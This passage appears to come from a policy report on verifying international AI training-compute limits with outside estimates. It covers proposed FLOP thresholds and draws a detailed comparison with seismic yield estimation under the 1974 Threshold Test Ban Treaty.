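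Base rates also matter for the 99.9% probability at the start. An estimate of 6.6 × 10^26 is about 94 times as likely if the developer trained at exactly that value as it is if the developer trained at exactly 10^26. If only one developer in 20 cheats, the odds before the estimate are 19 to 1 against cheating, and the probability of a violation after it is 83%.

The problem gets worse when the observer is looking for hidden data centers among many other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 17 to 66 of the data centers above 10 MW, and inspectors could probably visit that many. It would wrongly flag 500 to 1,500 of those above 0.1 MW.

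*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that an agreement will soon collapse if a verifier treats every technical anomaly as a deliberate violation. But if the parties can always blame a malfunction, the threat of detection will no longer deter violations. The draft proposes that the parties agree in advance on a procedure for investigating anomalies that ends with a clear finding of error or intent. Outside estimates need such a procedure even more than the devices in the draft do, because their results are normally ambiguous.

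### Parties that know the method

The calculations so far assume that errors are random, and so as likely to expose a violator as to hide one. But a violator who knows how the observer makes estimates can skew the errors so that most of them help hide the violation.

This doesn't require deception. Epoch AI publishes its methods and many of its estimates, and a developer knows the true figures for its own sites. Suppose a developer has ten sites and the errors in the estimates of their installed compute are independent, with a spread factor of 1.8. The most underestimated site will typically have about 1.7 times its published compute figure, and the developer can train there.

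A determined violator could also put more servers behind the same cooling equipment, install newer chips than its known purchases suggest, or announce outside customers for a site that it uses alone. If it pushed each of the five links one log standard deviation in its favour, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 3.8, whereas independent random errors of the same size would typically combine to a factor of only 1.9. The 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the running example would look like 1.7 × 10^26, inside the undecided band for a limit of 10^26. An observer who would normally catch a violator at eight times the limit 95% of the time would then miss it about two-thirds of the time.

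Keeping the method secret makes this harder, but other states have less reason to trust evidence from a method they can't examine. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which experts vet some details publicly and the verifier keeps others confidential. They also point out that a rational cheater will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch it, so better estimates of known sites help little if building a hidden one is easier. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals them, though they consider concealment difficult at the upper end. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could carry out the whole run in the running example.

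### The case for and against outside estimates

Most researchers who work on verification give outside estimates a supporting role, partly because observers can learn little from a building about how its owner uses it. Baker and colleagues call satellite images and public documents "less robust" than their main methods, which rely on features of the chips, devices attached to them, or people. Harack and colleagues consider monitoring without the other state's cooperation "of limited use" for rules about computations. They describe power draw and heat as a noisy proxy for what the chips are doing. They add that even detailed power readings from inside a data center can't yet be used to identify the type of work reliably.

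This objection is strong against using satellite images to enforce rules about particular models, but weak when the limit is on installed compute. Even perfect instruments in every declared building would reveal nothing about undeclared ones, and Harack and colleagues also see a crucial role for outside monitoring in making it harder for states to leave sites out of their declarations.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* raises a broader objection that would apply even if compute totals were exact. States may want to ban unapproved models, or to forbid the use of approved ones in covert influence campaigns. A developer could break such rules while staying within every compute limit, so inspectors would learn little from total training FLOP or from the split between training and use. The draft instead proposes devices that record a commitment to all data passing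 through a data center's network, so that inspectors can later check individual pieces of work.

The objection is convincing for rules of that kind, but it doesn't apply to an estimate of a total when the rule limits that total. The recorders also cover only the hardware they are connected to, so the draft calls for additional measures against hidden workloads, and someone still has to establish how much hardware exists.

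Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips rather than look for data centers. They argue that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips, each of which needs only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They also think a state could secretly obtain hundreds of megawatts for a distributed run. Power monitoring alone would mostly find ordinary data centers, because more than 80% of data center power in 2024 went to uses other than AI. An agreement would regulate the chips themselves, and fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones.

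A complete and reliable list of chips would settle whether a site obeyed a limit on installed compute. It would help less with a limit on training compute, lowering the example's spread factor only to 2.3. The smallest violation the observer could catch 95% of the time would drop from about eight times the limit to about five. Tracking new chips also doesn't locate chips that companies bought before tracking started. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking covered every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction, and think monitoring data centers alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where the other side has fewer ways to hide them.

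The best argument for outside estimates is that they can be made without the other side's consent or new technology. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, experts disagree about whether verification devices in AI hardware could work between rival states. Optimists expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists consider it impossible.

An outside estimate can justify a request for more information even when it is too uncertain to prove a violation. Baker and colleagues outline a series of responses to ambiguous findings, starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations. Later steps include more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns of computing clusters and partial penalties. An estimate inside the undecided band might support the first two steps, but it would be weak grounds for a shutdown, which would harm an honest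 party.

### Proposed limits

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, and four of them specify compute limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set it at 10^27 FLOP.

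The last column below is the number of H100-equivalents that would reach the limit in 100 days at the utilization in the running example. A thousand H100-equivalents need about 1 MW.

| Prohibited above | Proposal | Undecided band for k = 2.8 (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 3.6 × 10^23 to 2.8 × 10^24 | 150 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3.6 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^25 | 1,500 |
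| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 3.6 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^27 | 150,000 |

For the two lower limits, the main difficulty is finding the site. The satellite study behind Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of 10 MW missed all four smaller data centers in its sample. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. An observer can apply an undecided band only after finding the site, so enforcing limits this low depends on tracking chips and inspecting sites.

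A site that can perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days is large enough to see, but its compute is hard to estimate. For a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the running example is in the undecided band, with a 25% chance of a violation under the flat prior. A violator would have to use nearly 8 × 10^27 FLOP before the observer had a 95% chance of catching it.

Miotti and colleagues also propose a limit on processing speed of 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre proposes one of 10^20 FLOP/s. If these limits applied to a site's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, they would equal about 5,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents. The example site's peak speed of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s is four times the higher limit. This is well above the undecided band for installed compute, so the observer could report a violation without knowing whether the site had ever trained a model.

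Both proposals would also require a licence for training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP at which training would be prohibited. This gap is much wider than the eightfold excess an outside observer needs for reliable detection. The estimate for the running example is 66 times the licensing threshold, so if the site did train a model, the observer could be almost certain that the developer needed a licence. The licensing authority could then demand the chip counts and training records that would show whether the run had exceeded 10^27 FLOP.

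## How did a nuclear treaty cope with estimates uncertain by a factor of two?

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield (the energy an explosion releases) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither side could measure the other's yields directly, so each inferred them from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. American officials said their estimates were accurate to "a factor of two".

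Verification probably didn't determine the treaty's limit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100, and his Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, but 150 kilotons interfered least with the American weapons programme.

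### From ground motion to kilotons

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains the calculation. It usually starts with P waves, the first waves to arrive from an explosion. For each seismic station, analysts calculate

magnitude = log₁₀(A / T) + B

where A is the size of the ground motion, T the duration of one wave cycle, and B a correction for distance. They average the results over many stations and then find the yield from

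magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield) + site correction

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield, in this case American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

Magnitude is a logarithm, so a fixed error in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a fixed factor. The United States kept its value of the slope, b, for P waves secret, but the Office of Technology Assessment gives a formula for Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. Its slope is about 0.76 near 150 kilotons. If P waves have a similar slope, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.1/0.76), or about 1.35. Magnitude readings from single stations have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4, so analysts need many stations and a correction for each.

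The "factor of two" described a 95% interval. If a country tested at exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and one in 40 would be above 300. The equivalent 90% interval has a spread factor of 1.8, the same as for the installed compute of the site in the running example. When the two sides negotiated the treaty, "factor of two" referred to a 90% interval, or a spread factor of 2. Officials later adopted 95% because it was the more convenient convention, so the same phrase came to describe a more accurate method.

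### The rock under Nevada

Part of the error was the same for every Soviet test. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot rock deep beneath its test site absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits them well. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a stronger signal than an American one of the same yield, so the Nevada formula overstated Soviet yields.

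An American test in 1965 had shown the size of the problem. The Longshot explosion, on an Alaskan island whose rock also transmits seismic waves well, had an announced yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

Seismologists could estimate the correction for Kazakhstan without visiting it, because surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock. They found that for surface waves of the same strength, P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 higher at the Soviet site than in Nevada. With a slope of 0.76, a difference of 0.35 means that the uncorrected formula overstates yields by a factor of about 2.9, so it would typically give about 430 kilotons for a test at the legal limit.

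In 1977, a scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring centre unanimously agreed that a correction was necessary. According to van der Vink and Paine, it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. If the full correction was 0.35, a 150-kiloton test would still be estimated at about 250 kilotons after half of it was applied. Because the panel built its caution into the central estimate, the resulting overestimates looked like evidence about Soviet behaviour. A wider interval around the best estimate would have expressed the same doubt without making compliant tests look like violations.

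### "Likely" violations

Both governments said they were observing the limit, although the US Senate hadn't approved the treaty. But from 1976 the Air Force centre reported Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

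Supporters of the accusation distrusted the site correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a 1984 paper from a conservative think tank, objected that the Carter administration had used the correction to turn readings of around 300 kilotons into compliant ones. Supporters also pointed out that several Soviet tests had much higher P-wave magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown about two years after the treaty was signed, as if the Soviets had first obeyed the limit and then stopped.

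Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for differences between the test sites. The magnitudes alone couldn't settle the dispute, which was about how to convert them into yields. As for the larger explosions, the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that testing in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviets might have moved their larger tests there from the Arctic.

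The study also lists estimates by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a site correction of 0.35, the P-wave estimates run from 140 to 176 kilotons and average 153. Random scatter tends to push the highest readings in any group upwards, so these estimates are about what one would expect if the Soviets were testing up to the limit. But reducing the correction by 0.1 would raise all six estimates by about 35%, to an average of roughly 207 kilotons.

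With a lower correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, but so did about as many American tests when analysts used the same method. The critics weren't wholly independent, because van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Sykes was on its advisory panel. Stronger evidence came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and also concluded from statistical studies that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit.

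The two sides also disagreed about what the uncertainty meant. In 1987, a Pentagon official told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have, "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". This made an unlikely extreme sound almost certain. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kilotons or below. It put the chance of all such tests being estimated that low at 1 in 1,600 for two tests and 1 in 64,000 for three.

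The last two figures are too reassuring because they treat the errors as independent. In Nevada, where site differences didn't matter, P-wave estimates were accurate to a factor of 1.45 at 95% confidence. If the random scatter in Kazakhstan was the same, a shared site error accounted for about 71% of the variance behind the factor-of-two uncertainty. Two 300-kiloton tests would then both be estimated at 150 kilotons or less about once in 120 cases, and three tests about once in 220. A violator still couldn't rely on the shared error to hide its tests without knowing which way the American correction was wrong, and in practice the correction seems to have made Soviet tests look too large.

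The study's suggested threshold for a violation is also too strict unless estimates become much more accurate. The study compares the treaty with a speed limit and suggests that a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons would show a likely violation. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, at least a quarter of tests at exactly 150 kilotons would read above any threshold in that range.

### Measuring a few explosions on site

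Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining estimates from different types of waves. In Nevada, the 95% uncertainty factors were 1.45 for P waves, 1.74 for Lg waves and 2.13 for seismic moment, a measure based on surface waves. The rule for combining independent estimates gives a factor of 1.33 for all three together, and researchers found the same factor when they tested the combination on American explosions. But combining the estimates doesn't remove the remaining site error.

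| Method | Factor at 95% | Spread factor (k) |
|---|---|---|
| P waves at the Soviet site, as officials described them | 2 | 1.8 |
| Several wave types, without calibration | 1.5 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Several wave types, with calibration | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| On-site cable measurement, as claimed | 1.3 | 1.25 |

*Calibration* here means measuring the seismic signal of an explosion whose yield is known from other evidence. The difference between the seismic estimate and the known yield gives the correction for other tests at the site, including past ones. By the k² rule, the smallest violation an observer would catch 95% of the time is about 480 kilotons for the first row of the table and about 230 kilotons for the third.

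Under the original treaty, each side would give the other the yields of two tests for each geologically distinct area once the treaty was ratified. But the Senate delayed ratification, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough, which held up the data that would have made the estimates more accurate. The two governments exchanged the data in June 1988. Skeptics reasonably objected that a yield reported by the Soviets was useful only if someone could check it.

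The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. This method also infers yield from the movement of rock, although officials called it a direct measurement. An error of one metre in the distance between cable and bomb changes an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. The claimed accuracy, a factor of 1.3, came from only four experiments in Nevada.

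In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, the American cables measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic stations measured 140. The American government declared the test compliant. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, the cCable measurements were still well within their claimed accuracy. But by the standard the United States had applied to the Soviets, the test might have counted as a violation.

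*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, by Sykes and Ekstrom, estimates the yield of the Soviet test at 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site measurements. The seismic estimate had an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at 68% confidence, equivalent to a spread factor of 1.5. The close match was therefore partly luck, but it would have been very unlikely if the site correction had been badly wrong.

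In February 1990, the Bush administration replaced "likely violation" with the weaker wording that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. After the two countries agreed on detailed verification protocols, the Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September, and it took effect later that year. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban had exaggerated the uncertainty to delay further limits. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted such a ban, but a former Pentagon official had described the same strategy approvingly in 1988.

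### Would calibration work for AI compute?

Suppose an observer derives compute per watt from Colossus 2 and applies it to Horinger. The result is too high by a factor of 2.5, close to the factor of 2.9 by which the uncorrected Nevada conversion overstated Soviet yields. Both errors come from applying a conversion that was right for one country's sites to another country's. Inspecting a few data centers of each type would help, as the joint experiment did. By counting the chips and measuring the cooling, inspectors could correct estimates for similar buildings they hadn't visited.

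Such a calibration would be more useful for a limit on installed compute than for a limit on training compute. The treaty's largest error came from the rock, which was the same for every explosion at the test site. In the running example, the largest error comes from the share of the data center used, which the operator can change from one run to the next.

An explosion is also a single event that releases its energy almost at once. According to the conference paper *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a 150-kiloton explosion is easy to detect and identify, and only its yield is contentious. An observer outside a data center, however, may not know that a training run took place. A developer can also split a run among several sites, whereas a country can't test a large bomb by setting off several small ones.

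Calibration also goes out of date much faster for AI. The rock beneath Kazakhstan hardly changes in a decade, so a measurement in 1988 could help settle an argument about a test in 1979. Chips and algorithms improve every year. Under the running example's assumptions, if inspectors established a developer's algorithmic efficiency exactly and then could learn nothing more for a year, their estimate would again be uncertain by a factor of 7.1.

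More seismic stations and other kinds of waves gave seismologists further evidence about an explosion's yield. No instrument outside a data center can provide such evidence about algorithmic efficiency, because the same chips can give off the same heat whether the software is ordinary or twice as efficient. Evidence about the software has to come from the developer's records or from tests of the finished model.

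The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty partly because they thought an occasional undetected test above the limit would bring little military advantage, while a sustained series would be noticed. An AI developer, however, needs only one successful run to get a model it can copy and use indefinitely. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, since weapon designers couldn't predict yields exactly. An AI developer has less need for that allowance because it can count its operations during the run and stop before reaching the limit.
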